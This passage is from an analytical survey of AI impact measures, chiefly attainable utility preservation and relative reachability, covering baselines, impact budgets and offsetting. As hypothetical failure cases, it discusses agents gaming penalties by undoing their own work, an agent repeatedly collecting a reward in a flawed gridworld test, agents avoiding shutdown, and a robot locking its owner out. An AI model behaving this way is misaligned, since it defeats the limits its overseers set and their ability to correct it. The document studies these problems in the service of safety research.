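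In 2018 Turner claimed that designers need neither list effects nor judge them good or bad. For a robot crossing a factory floor, they could supply goals loosely related to cleaning and stacking pallets, and he conjectured that the robot would then move around fairly carefully. Nobody judges an effect good or bad in this example, but Yudkowsky's definition is stricter. He counts the question of which variables are important as value-laden, and a designer who chooses pallets over the positions of dust grains has answered that question.

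Using random auxiliary goals would avoid having to choose them. Krakovna objected that most random goals would depend on things nobody cares about, such as the arrangement of air molecules. Turner expected them to work anyway for advanced agents, because power is useful for almost any goal. In experiments, agents with random auxiliary goals have avoided side effects. Turner also proposed two extreme cases, in which the only auxiliary goal is either the agent's own task or a trivial goal that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on. The trivial goal contains no information about what people want, and Krakovna agreed that her objection does not apply to it.

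AUP can be value-agnostic if its purpose is to limit an agent's power, but it depends on human values if designers want it to protect particular things, such as pallets, rivers or cats.

### Representation

Relative reachability depends on the representation, because it averages over states and the average depends on how many states the description contains. Suppose an agent breaks a vase, and reachability is undiscounted, so each state is either reachable or not. The agent can move a whole vase and rearrange the pieces of a broken one, but it cannot repair anything.

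| What the description records | Number of states | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the vase is whole or broken | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Also which of nine places a whole vase stands in | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Also which of nine patterns the broken pieces form | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The agent does the same thing each time, but the penalty varies by a factor of nine. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others. Suitable weights could remove the discrepancy, but the measure would no longer be value-agnostic.

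In a test case based on an example from Arbital, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or cause an ice age, which cools the data centre more efficiently. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, even a tiny disturbance eventually changes the position of nearly every air molecule. Normal cooling and the ice age therefore move about the same number of molecules by about the same amount. If the AI represents the world in terms of molecules, the two actions receive nearly equal impact penalties, so a penalty weighted heavily enough to prevent the ice age would also prevent normal cooling.

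A coarser description of the world can help, because the average motion of molecules across a region, which corresponds to its temperature, changes drastically in an ice age but barely changes under normal cooling. Simple averages fail in a second version of the case, where normal cooling shifts the world's hurricanes around and some strike empty land. The AI could instead direct hurricanes at industrial countries, which would stop their greenhouse gas emissions and make the data centre easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes is roughly the same under both plans, so a measure that counts hurricanes does not distinguish them. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may revise its own description of the world to predict better, and designers would then have no control over how coarse it is.

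Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of exact futures, averaged over all the disturbances that the AI does not cause. This seems to handle both versions of the hurricane example. Normal cooling leaves each city's chance of a hurricane almost unchanged, while the hostile plan raises it from slight to nearly certain. But the AI must remain uncertain about the weather. If it could predict exactly where each hurricane would go, normal cooling would also move some probabilities from 0 to 1. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that implemented the idea.

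Turner claimed that AUP avoids the need to define world states. To use relative reachability in the real world, an agent would have to turn its observations into a list of possible world states and decide how similar they are to one another. The auxiliary goals in the 2018 version of AUP score the agent's history of actions and observations directly, so the agent only needs a model that predicts what it will observe.

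He illustrated the difference with a choice between two actions. The first rotates a distant shell of the universe, which nobody can ever reach, by 180 degrees. The second ruins the Earth, except for what you need to survive. Under relative reachability, the rotation has the maximum possible impact, because none of the previously reachable states can now occur. But the rotation barely changes your ability to get what you want, while ruining the Earth is disastrous for it. Turner generalised this in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, where he called impact "subjectively objective". How much an event matters depends on whose goals and situation one considers, but once these are fixed there is a right answer.

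The example is persuasive as an account of what people mean by impact. But Shah pointed out that this account refers to what people actually want, whereas AUP has to use substitute goals because nobody can write down the real ones. He also thought that relative reachability could get much of the same benefit if designers described states by a few well-chosen features.

A stronger objection is that the agent's observations are themselves a description of the world. Krakovna mentioned a room that contains poisonous gas. If the agent has no sensor for the gas and the gas never affects anything it observes, a leak makes no difference to goals defined over its observations. Turner himself said that the penalty for playing Go well would depend on whether the agent modelled itself as a machine in the real world or as a player in an abstract game. The ideal version of AUP also gives more weight to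 goals with short descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the language used. The simpler versions of AUP in Markov decision processes define their goals over states, since there the states are the observations.

After discussing this with Shah, Krakovna worked out a condition under which the claim holds for measures defined over states. The states must be described as coarsely as possible while still separating any two situations to which the true human reward gives different values. Suppose people care whether a room contains a vase but not what colour the vase is. A goal of having a vase in the room gives the same result whether or not the description later distinguishes green vases from blue ones. But a random goal chosen after that distinction is added may reward only green vases, and the agent is then penalized for painting a green vase blue. Krakovna found that relative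 reachability meets the same condition if it considers sets of states, such as all those with a vase, instead of single states.

AUP's advantage is therefore weaker than Turner claimed. The 2018 version improves on measures that need a list of world states, but it depends on the agent's sensors instead. A version defined over states depends on finding the right description, and under Krakovna's condition, designers can be sure they have found it only if they know what people value.

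### Environment

An environment-agnostic measure works in any computable environment. Turner contrasted penalties worked out by hand for one small grid with *empowerment*, a general measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. "Works" can mean that the formula has a value in every environment, or that the agent behaves well in every environment. A penalty on lost empowerment can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent replaces one item on a conveyor belt with another, its empowerment may stay the same. The penalty would then be zero despite the side effect.

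The claim that AUP's formula meets this criterion has strong support. Its 2018 version covers all computable goals and assumes nothing about what the environment contains. Turner also proved that any action that changes the agent's ability to pursue its own goal also changes its ability to pursue at least one other goal. This is because an action can improve the agent's prospects only by making some favourable history more likely, and that history also scores highly under other goals. AUP therefore penalises every such action, in any environment, but the proof does not show that the penalty is larger for worse actions. The formula also assumes that time passes in separate steps and that the agent stands outside its environment, and Turner listed both as unsolved problems.

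Relative reachability is defined more narrowly, because its average requires either a finite set of states or a choice of weights. Even where it is defined, it can be useless. In the real world, no exact state ever recurs, and each action, including doing nothing, leads to a different set of possible futures. Everything that was reachable from the baseline is then unreachable from the actual state, so the measure assigns every action the same enormous impact. Krakovna thought that a well-chosen set of goals could avoid this problem. For example, breaking a vase makes the goal of having a vase harder to achieve whichever exact future occurs.

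There is much less evidence that either measure leads to good behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested the same formulas in several gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best results. They judged the results with a performance score that the agent never observed and that represented the designers' true preferences. This was a sensible way to compare the measures at their best, but it does not show that a penalty tuned in one environment would work in another. Human values also influenced the outcome through the choice of weight. Their method of estimating reachability assumed that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, which limited the environments they could test.

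Lindner and colleagues suggest a way to predict where a measure will fail. They call an action typical if agents use it for many different tasks, such as moving around. If an environment reacts chaotically to typical actions, the measure penalises everything the agent does, and the agent stays idle unless the penalty's weight is very low. Chaos is much less of a problem if only atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, set it off. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because an agent that can predict more distant consequences of each action has more to count.

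### Value-neutrality

Value-agnosticism is easy to confuse with value-neutrality, which Hubinger proposed as a better use for the mathematics of AUP. A measure is value-agnostic if one can compute it without knowing what people want. An action is value-neutral if it helps all goals about equally, whatever information went into choosing it. Hubinger applies the idea to a whole procedure $f$ that takes a goal $y$ from a set $Y$ and produces a policy for achieving it:

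$$\text{neutrality}(f, Y) = \operatorname{stdev}\big\{ V_y(f(y)) - V_y(\text{no-op}) : y \in Y \big\}.$$

$V_y$ is how well a policy does on goal $y$, in comparable units for all goals, and "no-op" is the policy of doing nothing. AUP takes the average size of the changes in the goals' prospects, while neutrality takes their spread. A low spread means that the procedure is about equally useful for every goal. If an action improves the prospects of two goals by 0.4 each, the AUP penalty before weighting is 0.4 and the spread is 0. If it improves one by 0.4 and worsens the other by 0.4, the AUP penalty is still 0.4, but the spread is also 0.4.

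Hubinger wants to know this because an AI may serve some human values much better than others. If it is good at pursuing goals that are easy to specify and poor at pursuing the rest, the easy goals will gradually prevail over the others, even if the AI is trying to help. However, neutrality cannot replace a limit on impact. Turner observed that avoiding deactivation is useful for almost every goal, so an AI that avoids being shut down might score as nearly neutral.

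The spread also depends heavily on which goals are in the set. For example, no procedure can help build perpetual motion machines, but a capable one can help a great deal with making paperclips. If $Y$ contains both goals, even a procedure that most people would call neutral has a large spread. Rescaling the goals might correct this, but nobody in the discussion knew how. Hubinger's list of future work also includes finding a way to do without a set that contains all the values people care about.

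## Whether impact is one quantity with a size and a limit

A measure that uses no information about goals, values or environments can still be an arbitrary formula, so Turner's list also requires a measure to be a "natural kind", meaning that it is based on one universal and crisply defined concept. Designers need such a concept to measure how large an impact is and set a limit on it. If "impact" is only a label for various things that people dislike, a single number may add up things that aren't comparable.

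### Natural kinds and unexplained rules

In philosophy, a natural kind is a category that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people who use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives gold as an example, because everything classified as gold shares an atomic structure that no other element has. The category "footwear under $100", by contrast, reflects only somebody's budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) mentions culinary vegetables as a case in between, because the category isn't arbitrary but depends on what cooks want.

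Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. Some hold that one natural kind cannot shade smoothly into another. For example, a chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, with nothing between them. A single word can also cover two kinds, as "jade" covers two different minerals. The philosopher John Dupré argues that there are countless legitimate ways to classify the same things, depending on one's theoretical interests. Some flowers commonly called lilies don't belong to the botanical genus of lilies, and on Dupré's view both classifications are equally good.

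If Dupré is right, a measure could be based on a real, well-defined concept that is still the wrong one for safety. The requirement is still useful, because Shah thought it was the only property that his constant, prohibitive penalty failed.

Turner's requirement that a design be "apparently rational" applies the same idea to the details. A designer could stop an agent from resisting shutdown by hard-coding the belief that it shouldn't keep people from pressing the off switch. Turner regarded this as a hack. His test was to imagine being the agent and plausibly explain one's behaviour without referring to a belief one is inexplicably never allowed to update. He expected a reasonable design to fail more gracefully than a patched one. He offered no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because a rule written for one situation gives no guidance in others.

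### Impact as a change in ability

Turner had nearly concluded that impact had no simple core. An agent that penalises itself for all effects on the world has a reason to stop other people from causing any, while an agent that ignores other people's effects has a reason to get them to cause harm on its behalf. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he traced the difficulty to the idea of "effects on the world" and started instead from people's ability to achieve their goals. People might define a bad impact as a decrease in that ability, and impact in general as any change in it.

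This definition covers two kinds of change that look different. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips uses up energy and materials, which are then unavailable for other goals. An agent that invents a powerful, widely applicable algorithm becomes better at almost everything. Making one paperclip, or improving an algorithm for one narrow job, has little of either effect. The definition agrees with ordinary judgement in these cases and explains why using up resources and acquiring them both seem important.

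The definition concerns what people can achieve, but AUP's formula measures what the agent can achieve. Turner used the agent's abilities because human abilities are complicated to model and because he thought this choice led to better behaviour. So even if the concept is a natural kind, AUP measures a stand-in for it.

Turner supported the concept with his theorem that an agent cannot change its prospects on its own goal alone. Let $u_A$ be the agent's own goal, $h_{<t}$ its history so far, $a$ an action and $\varnothing$ the null action. Theorem 1 states that if

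$$Q_{u_A}(h_{<t}\,a) \neq Q_{u_A}(h_{<t}\,\varnothing),$$

then there is some other utility function $u$ for which $Q_u(h_{<t}\,a) \neq Q_u(h_{<t}\,\varnothing)$.

A commenter objected to Turner's proof, which relies on other goals also giving a high score to whatever favours the agent's own. The proof doesn't define "high score" precisely, and an action that makes a good observation more likely may also make a bad one more likely, so the other goal's prospects need not improve. The theorem is still true, because $u = u_A/2$, the agent's own goal with every score halved, is a different utility function, and whenever the agent's prospects on $u_A$ change, its prospects on $u$ change by half as much.

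The short proof also shows that the theorem guarantees little, because the "other goal" may be a copy of the agent's own. The 2018 formula does not need the theorem to produce a penalty. It sums over all computable goals, including $u_A$, so it already penalizes any action that changes the agent's prospects on $u_A$. Turner's claim that no useful action escapes the penalty was justified, but the theorem allows the penalty for taking over a factory to be little more than the penalty for making a paperclip.

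### Impact on one agent and on nearly any agent

In 2019 and 2020 Turner divided impact into two kinds, according to whom an event matters to. *Value impact* matters to agents with particular values. He imagined robots on a distant planet that care only about collections of pebbles. They would be devastated if all their pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, which are worthless to them, but humans would hardly mind. *Objective impact* matters to agents in general. An asteroid striking the Earth would be a disaster for everyone living there, and also for a visiting robot, which could not collect pebbles if it were dead. Many events have both kinds of impact. In his example, a promotion at work has value impact because the person cares about the new position, and objective impact because the extra money is useful for many purposes.

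"Objective" here means that the impact hardly depends on the agent's goal, though it still depends on where the agent is. A person who finds $100 is objectively better off, but other people may not notice. A measure based on the agent's own abilities can therefore miss a distant catastrophe as easily as a distant broken vase. For example, an AI on Mars might devastate the Earth and lose very little of its ability to act.

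Turner did not draw an exact line between the two kinds of impact. One commenter gave the example of a non-transferable $100 voucher for a video game shop, which is useful for many goals but far from all. Another participant replied that, apart from contrived cases, natural events nearly always affect either a very small or a very large share of possible agents. This is an intuition, since there is no agreed way to count possible agents, and the voucher does not seem contrived. Objective impact is not a sharply separate kind in the way that chlorine and argon are.

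The distinction nonetheless makes it more believable that impact is a single concept, since a change in one's ability to get what one wants explains both the pebbles and the asteroid. But measuring the two kinds of impact requires different information. A measure can estimate objective impact from a fairly arbitrary set of goals, whereas value impact requires knowing whose values are at stake. For a designer, "impact" may therefore be one name for two different things.

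Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher who hosts AXRP, collected test cases for impact measures partly to keep attention on the behaviour people want from an AI. He warned that researchers may otherwise end up asking which principles seem most beautiful and natural, and admitted that he found this tempting too.

One of his cases, taken from Armstrong and Levinstein, suggests that the concept is less clear than it seems. A robot cook makes breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. If Charlie eats apricots, Alice wins, and if he eats biscuits, which he would prefer, Bob wins. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that serving biscuits should not count as high impact, because many minor things could swing such a close election. Filan was not so sure, since an AI free to settle many close calls could greatly influence the world. Both views are sensible, and a definition in terms of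 ability does not decide between them, because it counts the consequences of Bob's victory regardless of how easily something else could have caused it.

In early 2020, Turner thought it 95% likely that his theory describes how people feel impacted, but only 25% likely that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Filan's warning is compatible with both estimates, because a researcher can be right about what "impact" means and still have no safe penalty.

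### Size and irreversibility

Turner required a measure to penalise impact in proportion to its size and its irreversibility. Krakovna and colleagues required only that a measure penalise an irreversible effect more than a reversible one, and that further irreversible effects add to the penalty.

Suppose the agent can move a chair between two places in one room, taking one step each way. Another room has two vases, which the agent can break but not repair. The table compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, averaged over all states or goals. Calculations that discount for time use a factor of 0.99 per step. The last column uses hand-picked goals, one for the chair being in each of its two places and one for each vase being whole.

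| Action | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, discounted | AUP, one goal per state | AUP, hand-picked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the chair | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Break the first vase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Break the second vase | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All four versions penalize breaking a vase much more than moving a chair and add some penalty for breaking a second vase, so they satisfy the weaker requirements. But three of them penalize breaking the second vase only half as much as the first, although the vases are alike.

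The reason is that a room with $n$ vases has $2^n$ states, and each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of $1/2$ for the first vase, $1/4$ for the second and $2^{-k}$ for the $k$-th. With $\lambda = 100$, the agent loses 50 points for the first vase and about 0.8 for the seventh. If walking through a vase saves one point, the agent won't break any of the first six, but it would break a seventh if it had already broken six. The total penalty grows with every breakage, as Krakovna and colleagues wanted, but not in proportion to the damage.

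AUP has the same problem if its goals are to reach particular states, as they were in Turner's 2018 experiments. With one goal for each vase instead, every breakage adds the same penalty. Relative reachability could achieve this too if it used sets of states instead of single states. Each measure's sensitivity to size therefore depends on which goals or sets the designers choose, and they can choose well only if they know what counts as one unit of damage.

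Discounting makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Without it, the measure penalizes irreversible changes and ignores reversible ones. With it, losing immediate access to a state incurs a penalty of $1 - \gamma^k$ if it takes $k$ steps to get back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a change that takes 69 steps to undo is penalized about half as much as a permanent one. This is sensible, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it counts only time. If the agent could restore a state in one step by using a ruinous amount of resources, the measure would treat the change as almost fully reversible.

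They also propose a version that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the original, scaled by $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two. If the agent could replace a broken vase with one at a distance of 0.1, it would keep about 90% of the credit for that state. A permanent loss can then count as a small impact. The result depends on how someone defines the distance, and a collector of antique vases would define it differently from a florist.

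Turner made the bolder claim that AUP makes the size of an impact and its irreversibility the same thing. He did not elaborate, but the paperclip example suggests what he had in mind. Turning the planet into paperclips is a large impact because it would take so long to undo and because the energy would never come back. A loss that the agent can quickly repair hardly reduces what it can achieve. AUP can also rightly ignore the displacement of air molecules, which is irreversible but leaves most goals unaffected.

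The claim fails when the agent gains ability. Suppose the agent has ten equally weighted auxiliary goals and obtains a password that raises its prospects on each from 0.2 to 0.9. The penalty before weighting is 0.7, while permanently breaking a vase that matters to one of the ten goals gives a penalty of 0.1. There are good reasons to penalise obtaining the password heavily, but irreversibility isn't among them, because the agent could delete the password at once.

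Turner's own design also suggests that an impact's size and its irreversibility are separate. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a long-term penalty, based on the agent's abilities after it has finished its plan and waited, and an immediate penalty for impacts that fade before then, such as a temporary self-improvement. The agent receives the larger of the two. If size and irreversibility were the same thing, an impact that had disappeared by the end of the plan would need no separate penalty.

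Reversibility also depends on who can reverse the change. If a robot locks its owner out of a workshop and can unlock the door in one step, relative reachability and AUP both score the change as small, because both measure what the robot can do. The owner, who cannot open the door, may see the change as permanent. This is a more serious problem than the scoring of vases, because people want reversibility mainly so that they can correct mistakes themselves.

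It is also doubtful whether AUP measures an amount at all, because its total depends on how finely one divides a plan into actions. An amount such as the length of a road does not depend on how one divides it. Suppose the agent's prospects on a goal fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and then recover to 0.7. The total change is 0.1 if this is scored as one action, but $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ if the fall and recovery are scored as two. Turner pointed out that a finer division can only raise the penalty, which makes the agent more cautious. In a later comment, he tentatively reported a new version of the long-term penalty that seemed to give the same total however one divides the plan. Scores from the version he published are hard to interpret unless one knows the length of an action.

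### A budget counted in paperclips

A raw penalty of 0.003 tells a designer nothing about whether an action is safe. This is why the 2018 version of AUP has an impact unit. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends a signal, and at every time step the agent estimates afresh the penalty for sending it, written *ImpactUnit*. The agent then evaluates a plan by

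$$u'_A = u_A - \sum_k \frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}},$$

where the sum runs over the actions in the plan and the whole number $N$ is the budget.

One of Turner's examples uses $N = 1$ and an ImpactUnit of 0.5. The agent can knock over a bucket, which paints the next square, or enter a closet through a one-way door. It has four equally weighted goals: the square painted, the square unpainted, the agent in the closet, and the agent outside it. Knocking over the bucket rules out one goal, for a penalty of 0.25, or 0.5 after scaling. The agent's task is to have the square painted, which is worth 1, leaving 0.5 after the penalty. Entering the closet rules out two goals, for a scaled penalty of 1, and adds no reward, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

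The limit exists because $u_A$ lies between 0 and 1. Doing nothing carries no penalty, so it is worth at least 0. If a plan's scaled penalties add up to more than 1, the plan is worth less than 0 even if it achieves the goal perfectly, so the agent prefers to do nothing. The agent therefore never chooses a plan whose total expected penalty exceeds $N$ ImpactUnits.

The agent also has to keep track of the penalties it has already incurred. Suppose that pressing a button incurs a scaled penalty of 0.1 and is expected to yield 0.5 utility, but the agent happens to get nothing. If it evaluates only future plans, another press always looks worthwhile, and it may keep pressing indefinitely. Turner's fix adds past penalties to every plan that involves any action, so the agent gives up after about five attempts. The accumulated penalty resets at the end of each *epoch*, a long period such as a hundred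 years.

As in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the upper bound on the task's value keeps a huge gain from justifying a huge impact, an advantage over an ordinary weight $\lambda$ on an unbounded reward. The budget limits only the impact the agent expects, so an agent with a poor model of the world could cause much more than it predicted. Turner thought this unlikely as long as designers did not place the agent near the means of causing great harm. The budget also concerns the agent's abilities, so a limit of 100 paperclips could still allow more than 100 times the harm to people that making one would cause. Turner suspected that penalties for different actions would scale appropriately but listed this as an open question.

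The design needs two rules to keep the unit of impact from becoming too large. An agent could enlarge its budget by making the reference action more impactful, so any action it expects to have this effect receives a scaled penalty of 1.01. That penalty is more than the agent can ever gain, so it never takes such an action. Turner also suggested setting the unit to the smallest non-zero impact among about 50 similar actions, and then to the smallest ever calculated, so that an unusually large estimate would not loosen the limit.

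The other rule applies when the reference action has no impact and the formula would divide by zero. Every action except doing nothing then receives the penalty of 1.01. The agent stops and can signal that it has entered this state, so that its operators can take it offline. The reference action has no impact if, for example, the agent is certain that it will be shut down before the end of the epoch whatever it does. Its long-term ability to achieve any goal is then zero, whether or not it makes a paperclip.

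Turner used the same rule to argue that AUP passes Yudkowsky's test of an agent that suddenly controls every particle in the universe. Such an agent could undo anything, so making a paperclip would not change what it could achieve. The ImpactUnit would be zero, and the agent would do nothing. Turner called this result trivial. It also exposes a gap in defining impact as a change in the agent's ability. By that definition, nothing an all-powerful agent does has any impact, even wiping out humanity, and only the special rule restrains it. This is hard to reconcile with Turner's judgement that AUP is "apparently rational". The rules exist to produce the right behaviour where the concept gives the wrong answer, although they aren't beliefs that the agent may never revise.

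Turner also considered a less extreme case, in which an agent has a computer the size of a solar system. Because the agent keeps recalculating the ImpactUnit, he expected its budget to stay roughly the same. It might still make several times as many paperclips as a weaker agent, since it would find more efficient ways to use the budget.

Designers still need a way to choose $N$. Turner proposed starting with a very small value and raising it slowly until the agent became useful. Consider a careful plan worth 0.4 that has an impact of 3 ImpactUnits and a reckless one worth 1 that has an impact of 6. With $N = 6$, the agent gains nothing from either plan after the penalty, so it may as well stay idle. With $N = 7$, the careful plan is still worth slightly less than zero after the penalty, but the reckless one is worth about 0.14, so the agent carries it out. The budget works as intended, since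 the agent never exceeds 7 units. But the designers had no warning that raising $N$ to 7 would lead to the reckless plan, and they may never see the careful one.

Turner acknowledged that nobody can know which plans a higher budget permits before trying it, so he wanted designers to stop raising the budget as soon as the system was useful. Abram Demski objected that the scheme invites abuse by greedy human reasoning. Turner agreed, but he saw no reliable way to automatically find the lowest budget that is workable and safe without drawing on human values. He still preferred his scheme to one where nobody chooses the limit or knows it in advance.

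Demski's objection seems to deserve more weight than Turner gave it. An agent that earns money at $N = 50$ will probably earn more at 51, and each increase looks as harmless as the last. Turner later wrote that raising $N$ gradually would be safer if catastrophes require far more power than reasonable plans do, perhaps ten times as much. With a gap that wide, people could raise $N$ somewhat further than they needed to, but they would still have to stop before a catastrophe became possible. "Knowably low impact" therefore means only that the number of units is known to be low, which doesn't establish what those units let the agent do.

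### What the agent would have to compute

Turner's last requirement on this subject is that a measure should be computable or have a sensible approximation, and that future research could conceivably reduce the computation needed to a reasonable level. Relative reachability and AUP meet this requirement in different ways.

To compute relative reachability exactly, the agent must know how reachable every state is from every other and predict the baseline. A room with 20 objects, each either whole or broken, has about a million states and about a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form is impractical beyond gridworlds. In their later experiments, the agent initially assumed that no state could be reached from any other, then updated its estimates after each move. It trained for 10,000 episodes in each small environment and used a perfect model to predict the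 results of doing nothing. For more complex settings, they suggest using a limited set of representative states, which would reduce the computation but require a way to choose those states.

The ideal version of AUP would take far more computation, even if the agent had only a few goals. To find out how well it could do on one goal, the agent must consider the best action after every possible observation, over many steps. With 5 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are about $10^{17}$ histories to consider when looking 10 steps ahead. The agent must repeat this for each goal and each action in its plan, once with the action and once without.

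Learned value functions avoid this search. The agent learns one for each auxiliary goal, so the computation grows with the number of goals rather than the square of the number of states. However, Turner found that the learned version could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step, which the full definition requires. He ticked "plausibly efficient", which is fair only because the requirement is so weak, since he also wrote that he did not know how to make AUP tractable while preserving its other properties.

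Small errors matter more for the budget than for an ordinary penalty. Suppose that making a paperclip changes the agent's average prospects by 0.0001, but the agent's estimates are off by around 0.001. The estimated ImpactUnit is then mostly noise. If it comes out at 0.001, the agent's real budget is ten times what the designers intended. Using the smallest estimate made so far guards against this, but over thousands of time steps some estimate will probably be very close to zero, and the budget will then be too small to allow any action.

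## Offsetting, delayed effects and interference

Even an exact score can give an agent a reason to behave badly, because the agent can lower its penalty by moving the world toward the baseline. It can do this by undoing its own work (offsetting) or by stopping changes that people or nature would otherwise make (interference). Krakovna and colleagues attribute both problems to the choice of baseline, but the deviation measure also matters because it determines how much the agent gains.

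### Saving a vase and putting it back

Krakovna and colleagues test for offsetting in a gridworld version of the conveyor-belt task, in which the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it breaks. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the vase survives, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose the reward is 1, ten steps remain after the rescue, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.05 for each step the vase is intact. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, it ends up with 0.5. If it puts the vase back at once and the vase breaks three steps later, it ends up with 0.85. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, leaving the vase on the floor would give the agent −1, which is worse than doing nothing, so it would rescue the vase only because it could put it back.

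The size of this penalty depends on the deviation measure. Relative reachability counts only losses of reachability. Krakovna explained on AXRP that saving a vase causes a small loss if the measure discounts for time, because an agent with an intact vase needs a few steps to reach the states in which it is broken. With a discount factor of 0.9 and three steps, the reachability of such a state falls from 1 to 0.73. Without discounting it stays at 1, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so under this baseline it would penalise the agent for every goal that the rescue made easier.

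The reward in this test was also badly designed. In an early version, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off, collecting the reward each time. Krakovna stopped this by arranging the grid so that a returned vase moves ahead of the agent, which can never catch up. She has since become less enthusiastic about the test.

A comment on Turner's 2018 post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* gives a much more serious example. Suppose an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. If the agent is penalized for every departure from what would have happened otherwise, everything people do from then on adds to its penalty, because in the baseline there are no people. The agent would therefore have an incentive to offset the rescue.

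### Why AUP gains nothing by undoing an effect

The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives a penalty only once, when it rescues the vase and collects the reward.

Turner stated this as a formal result for the 2018 version of AUP. Let $P_n$ be the total penalty for the agent's first $n$ actions. No further action can reduce that total, because each new penalty is a sum of absolute values and cannot be negative:

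$$P_{n+1} = P_n + \text{Penalty}(a_{n+1}) \geq P_n.$$

This one-line proof is correct, but it rules out offsetting only when combined with the fact that AUP's penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Penalties under the initial inaction baseline are never negative either, so their total cannot fall, yet the agent puts the vase back because doing nothing would add a larger penalty. Under AUP, doing nothing after the rescue adds no penalty, while returning the vase adds zero or more, so the penalty never gives the agent a reason to undo anything. The same is true of any measure that uses the stepwise baseline and has no negative penalties.

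### Offsets arranged in advance

Turner distinguished between undoing an effect afterwards (*ex post* offsetting) and arranging beforehand for it to be undone (*ex ante* offsetting). As an example of *ex ante* offsetting, the agent could build a device that takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back at the press of one button. The agent would collect its reward without doing anything further.

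This is harder to exclude because a measure with inaction rollouts bases the penalty for the button press on what would happen if the agent then did nothing. The device would keep working, so the vase would end up broken, as in the baseline. Suppose a lasting rescue has a penalty of 0.3, while building the device and pressing the button have penalties of 0.05 each. The agent's total penalty is then 0.2 lower if it builds a device that undoes the rescue. Turner's proof doesn't cover this case because the agent avoids most of the penalty from the start, rather than reducing one it has already incurred. AUP's separate penalty for temporary changes might cover this particular device, but it isn't guaranteed to cover others.

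A ban on all such arrangements would go too far. Turner asked how an agent could build a self-driving car to take Bob to work if the measure penalised each of the car's movements separately from the rest of the plan. A car's brakes, for example, are meant to cancel the effects of its engine. But if a measure allows every arrangement made in advance, the problems of ex post offsetting return, with only some extra preparation required of the agent. Turner was unsure which arrangements to allow, and he doubted that one can, or should, cleanly separate the later effects of an action.

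He hoped to avoid the problem by checking the agent's intentions. The check would heavily penalise any action that did not improve the agent's prospects on its own goal compared with doing nothing. The part of the device that returns the vase earns no reward, so the steps that build it would fail the check. This works only if the agent's actions are small enough to judge separately. An action as broad as "go to the store and buy food" could include an offset and still serve the goal.

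### Whether an agent should clean up after itself

Filan disagreed with the requirement that a measure never encourage offsetting. He imagined an agent that turns the world into diamond mines, notices there are no humans left, and decides to put them back. In his other example, an agent's plan for cooling a data centre would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere, but the agent could cheaply build machines to bring it back to normal. He thought the agent should restore the world in both cases.

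Turner replied that he would prefer the agent not to create the mines at all. He thought of impact as building up over all of the agent's actions, not as the difference between the start and the end. A measure that treated destroying and then restoring humanity as low impact would allow basically anything, as long as the agent cleaned up afterwards. He found the nitrogen plan more reasonable, provided nothing went wrong with the machines. Filan agreed that the measure should forbid creating the mines, but argued that if they already exist, the low-impact choice is to repair the damage, and a measure that discourages this is flawed.

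Turner and Filan were partly talking about different moments. Turner was describing what the agent should choose at the outset, and Filan what it should do after something has gone wrong. Filan's point still counts against the stepwise baseline, because a penalty limits only the impact that an agent expects. If the agent causes a disaster by mistake, the stepwise baseline treats the disaster as the new default, and the penalty then discourages repairing it because the repair would be a very large change compared with doing nothing.

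The initial inaction baseline has the opposite fault. Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent had a large impact before it began to reason about impact, this baseline would push it to reverse everything it could, regardless of the harm. They worry especially about changes made long ago, because people may since have made decisions that depend on them. For example, if an agent built a dam by mistake and a town now gets its water from the reservoir, the agent should not drain it.

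A rule for telling good offsets from bad ones seems to require information about human values. One participant in Filan's discussion with Turner noted that an AI's arrival changes the nitrogen in the air and the neurons of everyone who learns that the AI exists. Both are departures from the baseline, so deciding that the AI should reverse the change in the air but not the change in people's brains already relies on human values.

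### The open door and the red light

Krakovna proposed a narrower distinction, that undoing an effect is bad if the effect is part of the task's objective and good if it was only a means to that objective. The whole purpose of the conveyor-belt task is to keep the vase intact, so the agent should not break it afterward. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the other case with an agent that has to go to the store.

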